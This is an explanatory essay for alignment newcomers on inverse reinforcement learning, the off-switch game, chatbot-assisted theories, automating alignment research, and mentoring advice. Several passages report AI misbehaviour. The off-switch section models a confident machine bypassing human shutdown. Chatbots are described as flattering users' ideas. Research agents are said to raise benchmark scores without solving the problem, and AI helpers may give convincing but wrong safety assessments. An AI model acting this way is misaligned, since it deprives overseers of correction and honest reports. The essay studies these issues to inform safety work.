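Human feedback and iteration both depend on people judging what an AI has done. Newcomers with a taste for theory often suggest that the machine should instead work out human values by watching how people behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and learns to behave in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers the reward function that would best explain it. If a commuter regularly takes a train that is ten minutes slower but has empty seats, the machine may infer that a seat is worth ten minutes to her. The idea is appealing because people's choices reveal a lot that they would never think to write down.

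People also make mistakes, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are mistakes. A commuter who takes the slow train every morning may prefer it, or she may want to arrive early and not know about the fast one. She behaves the same way in both cases, so watching her for another year won't show which is true. To infer what she wants, the machine needs some assumption about how people go wrong.

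A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they sometimes choose the worse option but seldom when a lot is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this by having a person accept something worth U to them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where a larger b means more mistakes. This formula fits occasional slips much better than habits. Suppose that not smoking today is worth 10 to someone and that b is 5. The formula gives a 12% chance that she smokes anyway. If each day's choice is independent of the others, the chance that she smokes ten days in a row is less than one in a billion, so a machine that uses the formula and observes only her behavior will infer that she prefers to smoke.

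One reply is to let the machine interact with the human instead of only watching. In 2016 the same four researchers proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a machine get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The machine starts with a range of guesses and narrows them by observing the human, who has a reason to act in ways that teach it. It may also do better by asking before it takes a drastic step. Sharing the reward keeps the machine from simply copying the human. If it learns that someone loves marzipan, it should buy them some, not develop a taste for marzipan itself.

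Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) still depends on the machine's model of how people make mistakes. It also assumes that a person has roughly consistent values and that the machine's initial hypotheses include them. If they don't, the machine will settle on the closest wrong hypothesis, and more observation will only make it more confident in that hypothesis.

Much of IRL is now ordinary practice, because a reward model also infers a hidden reward from people's choices. The widely used Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, has the same S-shaped formula as the model of a noisily rational person, with the difference in reward between two answers in place of U. It has a similar weakness, because when raters favour agreement by mistake, the reward model rewards agreement as if they valued it. Someone who proposes IRL as an alternative to human feedback is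 therefore proposing a similar method, and should explain why everyday behaviour would be a better guide to people's values than raters' choices.

### Rules, isolation and the off switch

Other first ideas would limit what an AI can do, whatever it values. Fixed rules are perhaps the most familiar. The people who write them have to foresee the situations they will cover, and developers then have to get the model to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI still released the flattering update. Rules are still useful because testers can check a model against them, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

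Isolation means running the AI on computers with no outside connection. This prevents some accidents, but the AI is useless if nobody reads its output, and if people read it and act on it, the AI affects the world through them. Checking the output first would help, but that gets harder as the AI becomes more capable, which was the original problem.

Newcomers also rediscover the off switch. Alan Turing talked about turning off the power of a thinking machine in a 1951 radio address. The usual objection is that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a machine that is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A capable machine with a fixed goal would therefore have a reason to disable the switch, even without an instinct for survival.

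Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer this objection with a game in the style of CIRL. A machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. It aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0.

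- Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person stops the harmful action.
- Deferring to a person who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7.

With a perfect judge, the machine does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But with the judge who is wrong 30% of the time, the machine does better to go ahead without asking. If the person errs with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 11e and acting without asking is worth 7, so the machine stops deferring when e is more than 2/11, or about 18%.

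How much human error the machine tolerates depends on how sure it is about the action. The table varies the machine's estimate of the risk and keeps the payoffs the same.

| Estimated chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

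The bottom row shows a serious problem for the whole approach. As the machine learns more about what people want, it becomes more certain, and a machine that is 99% sure will let a person switch it off only if that person almost never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a machine has less reason to allow this if it is very certain what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

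This does no harm when the machine's estimates are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. It is dangerous when the machine is confident and wrong. Suppose it estimates the risk at 1% when the risk is really 10%, and people misjudge one case in ten. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 7 and deferring 7.9, so the machine has bypassed the switch in the kind of case where people would most want it.

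The example is a little unfair to the human judge, who would probably be more careful about a loss of 20 than about a gain of 10. Under the noisily rational formula, someone who blocks 30% of the good actions would let through only about 16% of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6.0, still less than 7, because most of the loss comes from blocking good actions.

Making the machine extremely unsure about everything doesn't solve the problem, because it then couldn't pick out useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this drawback was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. In their game, the person is also the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn about the person's values in another way, its best plan might be to disable the off switch, find out more and then decide.

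People can also argue for off switches without claiming that they would work against an AI trying to get round them. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to have a plan for shutting down large models promptly. Some people thought this clause hardly mattered, because staff could pull the plugs within a few hours anyway. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, thought it was one of the bill's most important parts. Raemon expected that it would often be unclear whether a given AI needed stopping, which is a reason to have the plan before people start arguing about it.

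### "Not guaranteed to work" and "not robust"

Newcomers who hear one objection after another may conclude that the experts want certainty. A commenter under Wentworth's post worried that perhaps no idea in alignment is guaranteed to work, and researchers will end up with a collection of half-developed ideas, each dropped when somebody found a way it might fail.

Wentworth agreed that this could happen in principle, but thought that people often misunderstand the objections. He distinguished a plan that isn't guaranteed to work from one that isn't robust. A new field always has surprises, so a plan that fails at the first one will fail. When a researcher says "your plan fails in case X", X is usually one example from a large class. Newcomers often answer that X is unlikely. That may be true, but it doesn't help much because the other cases in the class remain.

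Suppose a plan faces twenty possible surprises, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. If any one of them would ruin the plan, it succeeds only 36% of the time, even though its defender can truthfully call each surprise unlikely. If the plan can absorb one surprise and fails only when two or more occur, it succeeds 74% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to human feedback. Someone who hears that raters reward flattery might suggest penalizing it. This is an improvement, but flattery is only one way an answer can look better than it is. An answer can also use a confident tone, cite a long list of references that nobody will look up, or include a program that passes only the tests its reviewer happens to run. A more robust plan would give raters a way to find mistakes they weren't looking for.

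Several readers still thought researchers dismiss ideas too quickly. One said nobody had clearly explained why rewarding an AI for making people smile is certain to fail, rather than a terrible idea that will probably fail. Wentworth answered that in such a young field nobody can prove that an idea will fail, for the same reasons that nobody can prove it will work. If an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on, and perhaps one or two should keep working on it so that the field doesn't put all its effort in the same place.

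Another commenter was more worried about the effect on newcomers. Suppose someone proposes an idea, and a more experienced person gives a reason it won't work. That reason might be wrong, but a newcomer used to hearing such verdicts from a mentor is unlikely to spot the mistake, and might have been more willing to argue with a published paper. Wentworth said he gave the people he trained very little feedback on their ideas for this reason, and preferred them to look for holes in their own plans with their peers.

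The off-switch game supports the critics to some extent. A newcomer could easily have dropped the idea of an off switch after hearing the well-known, one-sentence objection to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead noticed that the objection assumes the machine is certain of its goal. Removing that assumption gave them a theorem about when a machine will defer and a clearer idea of when it won't. Shapira and colleagues similarly turned a complaint about human feedback, that "raters like flattery", into a condition researchers can measure. Neither result solves alignment, but both show that people can do useful work on an old idea if they know the objection to it and can say when that objection applies.

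### Alignment theories written with a chatbot

In LessWrong's *Open Thread* (2023), a newcomer asked for feedback on a simple alignment method. Because it was so simple, they suspected others had already considered and discarded it, and they asked about earlier work and possible pitfalls. A newcomer with the same idea in 2025 might have asked a chatbot first, and it might well have told them they had made a breakthrough.

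In July 2025, Raemon wrote that LessWrong was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who believed they had discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table suggested an average closer to eight, up from less than one before. These figures include users without alignment proposals, but *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, written after Raemon asked for something to show such users, lists a new "framework for AI alignment" among the typical signs, often one involving evolution or recursion.

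One reason so many of them came to LessWrong may be that chatbots recommended it. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this kind of material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions.

About eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more that looked like real research. The people posting these said they had spent months on machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT, such as removing parts of a network to see what changed. Many said they weren't experts but had tried in good faith to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

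*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* traces chatbots' enthusiasm partly to human feedback. Developers train chatbots to give replies that people rate highly. If a conversation suggests that the user would like to be a serious researcher on the edge of a discovery, the chatbot responds as an assistant would in a film about that researcher. By the post's rough estimate, a chatbot will call any idea good if its coherence is above three out of ten. Asking it to be "brutally honest" makes it criticise everything, which is no more informative. A newcomer who proposes to solve alignment with human feedback may therefore get encouragement from a chatbot that illustrates the main objection to the proposal, which is that such training rewards replies people like even when they are wrong.

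That post describes the models of mid-2025, and later ones may be better critics. Still, a newcomer shouldn't treat a model's praise as evidence without knowing how often it praises bad ideas. Suppose one proposal in twenty is worth pursuing, and a chatbot praises all of the good ones and 80% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it praises five good ones and 76 bad ones, so its praise raises the chance that a proposal is good from 5% to about 6%.

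eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, recommends two checks. The first, which is quick, is to give a written summary to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations, and ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is. People should decide how much weight the verdict will have before they see it. If it is bad, they shouldn't take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably talk them out of it. The second check takes more work. It is to state a specific hypothesis, record what it predicts and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

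The commenter Charlie Steiner thought this second check reflected too narrow a view of science, and that it was more important for people to know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced. This seems right for conceptual alignment proposals, many of which can't be tested by experiment yet. Someone whose plan depends on human feedback can at least ask what happens when the raters can't recognise a wrong answer, and someone whose plan depends on a machine being uncertain can ask what happens as it becomes certain. If they can't answer from the proposal itself, the chatbot's mathematics probably won't help.

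Forums have responded by limiting what newcomers can post. LessWrong at first barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text, and its 2026 policy for them is still close to that. It now also automatically rejects most established users' posts that score too high on an AI-writing detector, unless the AI-written parts are in labelled blocks. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, lets readers choose whether to read AI-written posts, and since July 2026 it has automatically labelled posts by how much of the text seems AI-written. Its moderators had seen many posts that looked good but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth.

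These rules probably reject some good work. One LessWrong user argued that people who do good alignment research with AI shouldn't also have to persuade others to read it despite the AI. eggsyntax agrees that a chatbot's involvement doesn't make an idea wrong. But moderators who get a dozen such posts a day can't study each one, and the time they spend on them leaves less for newcomers who would learn from a reply. In its standard rejection notice, LessWrong advises people who want to try again to write something short, built around their strongest argument. For a familiar alignment proposal, that argument should usually be the writer's answer to the objection that defeated earlier versions.

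## Is "train an AI to help align AI" a beginner's mistake?

Training an AI to help align AI is the most common first idea on Wentworth's 2022 list, and it also has many experienced supporters. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), but warn that it could mislead people badly. A newcomer may hear one researcher dismiss the idea and then discover that a leading AI company is trying it.

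### Three versions of the idea

Wentworth's examples differ in what the AI does. It could interpret another AI, criticise another AI's plans, or do alignment research itself.

An interpreting AI would turn what goes on inside a model into something people can read. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a recent, similar method, introspection adapters, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning (later, more specialised training). Researchers can check such a report if they trained the behaviour into the model themselves, but otherwise they may have little other evidence.

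People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct report. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague with interpretability tools finds that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. But the text that usually follows such a question has nothing to do with whether this plan is good.

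A critic could point out flaws that people would miss. But if people reward it for criticisms they find convincing, it may learn to be convincing rather than correct, which is also a weakness of human feedback. It is also hard to interpret a critic finding nothing. Suppose one critic misses 20% of fatal flaws. Three such critics would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent. But if 15% of flaws are invisible to every copy of the model, three copies will together miss about 15%, hardly better than one.

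All three versions need a helper that people can trust. If people can't tell whether a powerful AI is aligned, they can't tell whether an equally powerful helper is either, so the proposal seems to assume the problem is already solved. The usual answer is to start with an AI weak enough for people to check, use it to help assess a slightly stronger one, and repeat. Each assessment is easier, but more of them have to be right. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

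### Judging work that people couldn't do themselves

Wentworth's main objection is to the third version, and it would apply even if the AI helper meant well. He borrows a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. The client doesn't know enough to make a coherent request, choose a competent expert or notice bad work. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to be in the same position, and unable to improve by trial and error because they wouldn't know when something had gone wrong. He advises them to learn as much as they can about aligning systems smarter than people, and thinks even partial knowledge would help.

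A later reviewer of the post replied that it is easier to check an idea than to come up with it. Otherwise, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody. But the reviewer thought this would help only people who proceed cautiously. A reckless company could ask its AI about alignment and then carry out whatever reckless plan the AI suggested.

How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if there is a clear way to tell whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, though some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has several. For example, researchers have to decide how much they can learn about a dangerous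 model from testing a safe one, and combine many results that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI helper could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if it doesn't deliberately sabotage the research, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Human researchers make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. But an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a very capable AI safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

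### The argument under Wentworth's post

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who comments as "evhub", considered these ideas reasonable research directions, though nobody knew how to make any of them work. He would tell a newcomer that they are "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet ideas for solving alignment. Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, had reached the same conclusion about some of their own ideas after someone at a conference acted out how Wentworth would respond to them.

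Wentworth didn't answer Hubinger in that discussion. His post about outsourcing, six months later, is the nearest thing to a reply. He argues there that most such proposals try to make the AI a better expert, which does little for a client who can't judge the work.

Radford Neal, the commenter mentioned in the previous section, worried that newcomers wouldn't question a mentor's mistaken objection. He thought progress might depend on somebody noticing such a mistake, rather than on newcomers giving up one idea after another until they found a new one.

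Wentworth usually gave the people he trained little feedback. The one exception was a few days of intensive feedback in an exercise where they learned to predict his responses. He called this building a "John model", to keep his opinions separate from theirs. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that similar exercises based on Eliezer Yudkowsky had on average harmed the field, because they pushed people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth answered that when he disagreed with participants, they sometimes said their John model had predicted it. This suggests that they could hold a different opinion from his, but not that they could tell when he was wrong.

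Neal's concern applies well to using AI to align AI. A newcomer who heard in 2022 that people can't judge work they couldn't do themselves might have dropped the idea immediately. If they had looked for exceptions, they would have noticed that people can judge some of this work when it comes with a score they trust. Much of the progress since then has been on problems that have such a score.

### What AI systems can do now

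In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given an alignment problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which often makes mistakes. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.97 means the strong model is right 79.4% of the time.

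Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including one that trains the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. Their best score was 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents because they worked a combined 800 hours, could submit unlimited answers, and sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

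The agents also behaved a little like Wentworth's newcomers. When they chose their own directions, they quickly settled on the same few, such as having a model learn from its own answers. They did better when the researchers gave each a different, loosely described starting direction.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with a larger group of people. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For seven of the faults, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents first overtook that idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to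 start from made no clear difference.

This comparison also favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and they contributed only about four per fault, while the agents' result for each fault is the best of roughly 150 methods. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of four about one. The agents' lead is therefore uncertain. The improvement over the untrained models is more secure, because the winning methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

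In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. They set eight AI research problems, on subjects such as training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Either a model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for both, with up to 40 hours of GPU time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as each task's best expert. At that rate, it would need about 17 GPU hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

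These problems came with a clear score too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. The experts never attempted this harder version, and might have slowed down as well.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive on such tasks. The experts did have a clear advantage in telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, an omission mentors will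 recognise from beginners' work.

None of this tests whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, which asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may have been little better than guessing. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that the researchers or the model had given a considered opinion, since the researchers apparently spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web.

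*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on specific approaches.

Both tests count agreement with human researchers as good judgement, so a model with better judgement than the field's could also score badly. They therefore only weakly support the claim, which AFFINE's organisers also make, that AI is better at solving well-specified problems than at finding the right question. The successful experiments support it better, because in each one people chose the problem and designed the scoring before the AI started. Wen and colleagues now expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

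### Can an AI scientist solve the rest?

Some newcomers want to do more than improve a score. They want to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy AGI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that this won't work. He doesn't expect any pause between the arrival of such an AI and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, because many companies are competing and AI gets better at some tasks long before others. By the time an AI is superhuman at safety research, he thinks, people will already depend on AI where it could do great harm. So far this looks right, since the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested were already on general release.

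Barak also doubts that there is one brilliant insight for an AI to find. He compares alignment to computer security, which relies on many imperfect layers of defence and takes years to put in place. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If an AI had invented a better method in 1996, those systems presumably would not have switched much sooner.

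He still wants researchers to use AI for safety work, and expects it to do a growing share. He objects to people who put off safety work because they expect an AI to do it later. This objection doesn't apply to a newcomer who wants to try an AI critic this month.

Others think AI could gradually take over more of the research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes starting with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that AI's work is hard to check in other fields too, including research that makes AI more capable, so many people will have a reason to solve the problem. The essay also accepts that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that a solution could arrive too late for alignment.

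Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to move from work people can check to work they can't, and neither is ready. One is to train an AI on tasks that people can judge and hope that its skill carries over to the rest, but nobody can directly measure whether it has. The other is to help people judge better, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones. This doesn't yet deal with pieces of evidence that share a hidden mistake, because each piece can look sound on its own.

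Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that is a measurable version of the first approach. A general solution would help train AI on questions that people can't reliably answer, so the failure in Anthropic's training system is disappointing. But the team tried only one method, once, and suspects that it didn't elicit the stronger model's knowledge.

### From a one-line idea to a research proposal

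Newcomers can use Hubinger's distinction between a topic and an idea to test a proposal. "Use AI to align AI" is a topic, because it doesn't specify what the AI will do, how people will know when it is wrong, or which result would make them abandon the approach. The table gives one possible starting question for each version.

| One-line version | A question someone could work on | A result that would count against it |
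|---|---|---|
| An AI can interpret another AI | Can a model that reports planted behaviours also report ones it picked up in ordinary training? | It misses behaviours that researchers find by other methods |
| An AI can criticise another AI's plans | Do people catch more deliberately inserted flaws when they have the critic's help? | They accept as many flawed plans as before, or start rejecting sound ones |
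| An AI can do alignment research | Does a method that agents found on small models still help a much larger one? | The gain disappears, as it did when Wen and colleagues tried it |

Answering any of these questions would leave most of alignment unsolved, but someone could start on them, and others could check the answers without trusting the AI. Anyone who claims that AI can also do the rest of alignment research still has to explain how people would judge the parts that have no score.

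Wentworth was right that the one-line version doesn't solve alignment, and his objection still applies to work that people can't check. But Hubinger was also right that the topic was worth studying, as the agents' results on measurable problems show. A newcomer who hears only that the idea is "known to be bad" can't tell which part of it failed. It would be more useful to explain that the idea fails when nobody can tell whether the AI's work is correct. The newcomer can then look for a problem where people can check the work, and may occasionally find, as Neal hoped, that the objection was wrong.

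## Why does the same advice help one newcomer and harm another?

Whether advice helps someone depends partly on what they were doing before they heard it. Suppose Ines and Viktor each have 24 weeks to get started in alignment research. Ines reads for 20 weeks before she begins a project. Viktor reads for four weeks, then starts a new project every Monday.

Suppose that four weeks of reading is enough, and that it takes two weeks of work to tell whether a project is promising. Suppose also that one project in three is promising, and that finishing a promising one takes four more weeks. Without advice, neither Ines nor Viktor finishes anything. Ines runs out of time, and Viktor drops each project before learning whether it is promising. The table shows what happens if a mentor tells both of them to "go fast" or both to "go deep".

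| | Told to "go fast" | Told to "go deep" |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Reads for 4 weeks, gives each project two weeks, continues the promising ones and finishes 1.7 on average | Reads for all 24 weeks and starts nothing |
| Viktor | Changes project twice a week, tries 40 and finishes none | Gives each project two weeks, continues the promising ones and finishes 1.7 on average |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds as long as Ines and Viktor start on opposite sides of a sensible middle. They also apply the same words to different decisions. Ines thinks "fast" is about when to start, while Viktor thinks it is about when to stop. She takes "go deep" to mean reading more papers, and he takes it to mean spending more weeks on each project. Neither can tell from two words which decision the mentor meant.

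### Rules that correct a habit

A mentor who mostly meets people like Ines will probably recommend speed, and one who mostly meets people like Viktor will recommend patience. Both may be right about the people they know. Scott Alexander's *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014) gives everyday examples, such as that some people need to hear that they are too hard on themselves and others that they should stop making excuses. Akash and Larsen make the same point by ending their list of seven traps with the law of equal and opposite advice.

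Nanda attached a similar warning to his 2025 advice on choosing what to work on. He wrote that some people get stuck in rabbit holes and need to get better at moving on, while others wait for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist and never do anything. He asked readers to focus only on the advice relevant to them, since they probably know which way they tend to go wrong.

Viktor may not know that he drops projects too readily, because dropping one every Friday can feel like good judgement. He could find support for it in Nanda's guide for beginners, which recommends reviewing larger projects every week or two and dropping them by default unless they seem truly promising. Nanda also warns that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing, but in a different post.

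Alexander worries about who hears the advice. A movement that praises selfishness, such as the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, might attract people who neglect their own needs and help them become healthier. Or it might attract people who are already too selfish and who then encourage each other, while those who needed the message are in a charity group, making each other more self-sacrificing. He has a friend in the first situation but thinks the second is usually more common, because it is easier to join a group that celebrates your inclinations than one that asks you to fight them. He gives no data for this.

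He therefore suggests treating the appeal of a piece of advice as evidence about yourself. If roughly as many people need the opposite advice, and you chose to be in the audience, for instance by following the blog that published it, the opposite advice deserves at least as much consideration. He exempts feedback given to a particular person. He also doubts that the rule would work literally, since some advice, such as not playing Russian roulette, suits almost everyone.

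His first question matters a great deal. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 50 are like Ines and 50 are like Viktor, and a post in praise of speed attracts 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. The post then reaches 15 people who need it and 30 who need the opposite. With 80 people like Ines and 20 like Viktor, it reaches 24 who need it and 12 who need the opposite. Reversing the advice makes sense for a typical reader in the first case but not in the second. Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers are of each kind, and mentors' impressions conflict.

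*The problem with giving advice* notes that some of Alexander's commenters pointed out that people should then consider reversing his advice too. One commenter had grown up with contradictory advice. People told them to try again when they began to give up on something, then, when trying again didn't work, told them it was insane to repeat something and expect a different result. Hearing both didn't help, because nobody explained when to follow which.

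### Do people look for advice that suits them?

Psychologists have tested the general tendency, though apparently not on researchers choosing how to work. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people made perceptual judgements or answered general-knowledge questions. Participants first got to know several advisers, then chose whose advice to take. When they could see whether their answers were right, they overwhelmingly preferred an accurate adviser to one who tended to agree with them. Without that feedback, they were biased towards advisers who agreed with them. When they had to choose between accuracy and agreement, individuals differed widely.

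Newcomers to research are mostly in the second situation. Nobody tells Ines in week ten that she should have stopped reading in week four. When feedback comes, it may be unreliable. Nanda's guide cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that found an independent committee would reject half of the papers chosen as highlights. Someone who gets a paper accepted after ignoring a mentor's advice therefore hasn't learned much about whether the advice was good.

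People can also word a question so that an adviser is likely to agree with them. The Irish Times (2025) describes five studies of decisions such as leaving a job, paying medical bills and renovating a kitchen. Participants looked for advisers they expected to agree with them and worded their questions to favour the option they secretly wanted. Ines might ask how much she ought to know before starting a project, and Viktor might ask whether it's all right to drop one that isn't working. A mentor could reasonably tell Ines "quite a lot" and Viktor "yes", and both would end up worse off.

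Advisers may adjust their answers too. *Do we advise as one likes?* (2025) found that advisers moved towards their advisee's opinion in most trials, and often gave it more weight than their own. This weakens Alexander's exemption for personal feedback. A mentor who knows what Viktor hopes to hear may be more reliable than a blog he picked himself, but the mentor's advice is not entirely independent of Viktor's preferences.

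All this supports, but doesn't establish, the idea that people seek out advice that flatters their habits. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes the evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them as only moderate. Agreeing with someone's answer to a quiz question also differs from approving of how they spend their week. To test the idea directly, someone would have to record how newcomers work, offer them a choice of advice, and see whether those who work slowly choose advice to slow down.

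The reader of Nanda's guide who kept following links to contrary advice, and so got less done, wasn't looking for agreement. But each article also gave them a reason to keep reading, which was the habit they needed to break. Someone can therefore accept advice that contradicts their plans and still do what comes most easily. Alexander's checklist would probably make matters worse for this reader, who would have to consider the opposite of every article as well. Nanda's suggestion of a weekend project seems to have helped, though the reader doesn't report what they did next.

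### What experts leave out

Experienced people stop noticing many of the decisions they make, so even a newcomer who wants to hear the whole truth may get only part of it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a small test in which researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up with the help of three other surgeons.

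- The experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge on average.
- They left out 14 of the 27 actions, and explained how to carry out only 3.6 of them.
- They left out 3.6 of the 5 decisions.

In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps without help and 66% when an interviewer asked questions designed to draw out the rest, so they still left out about a third.

Of the things the surgeons left out, the decisions are the most relevant to research, where much of the skill lies in knowing when to stop reading or abandon an idea. We can't infer from three surgeons teaching one operation how much alignment mentors omit. The surgeons' lessons could be compared with a list of correct steps, but nobody could write such a list for alignment research, so a mentor's omissions are harder to detect, including for the mentor.

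In medicine and similar fields, filling the gaps seems to help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that found a large advantage for teaching based on interviews of this kind (a Hedges's g of 0.87). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would do better than about 81% of the comparison learners. But for most of these skills, experts can agree on the right steps once someone gets them to list the steps.

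Another reason for unhelpful advice comes from *The errors of experts* (2021), which argues that expertise can make people less inclined to see a task from someone else's perspective, so they misjudge what novices know. Someone who has supervised twenty papers may find it obvious that going fast doesn't mean dropping an experiment before it has produced any information, but Viktor can't know this unless someone explains it.

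Nanda noticed a similar problem in his own advice. His September 2025 guide uses "productivity" for the quality that an earlier post called "moving fast", and a footnote explains that the earlier name may have confused some people. The guide adds that being productive can mean spending five minutes listing possible next steps and choosing the best one before starting work. That example would teach Viktor something he couldn't have worked out from "go fast".

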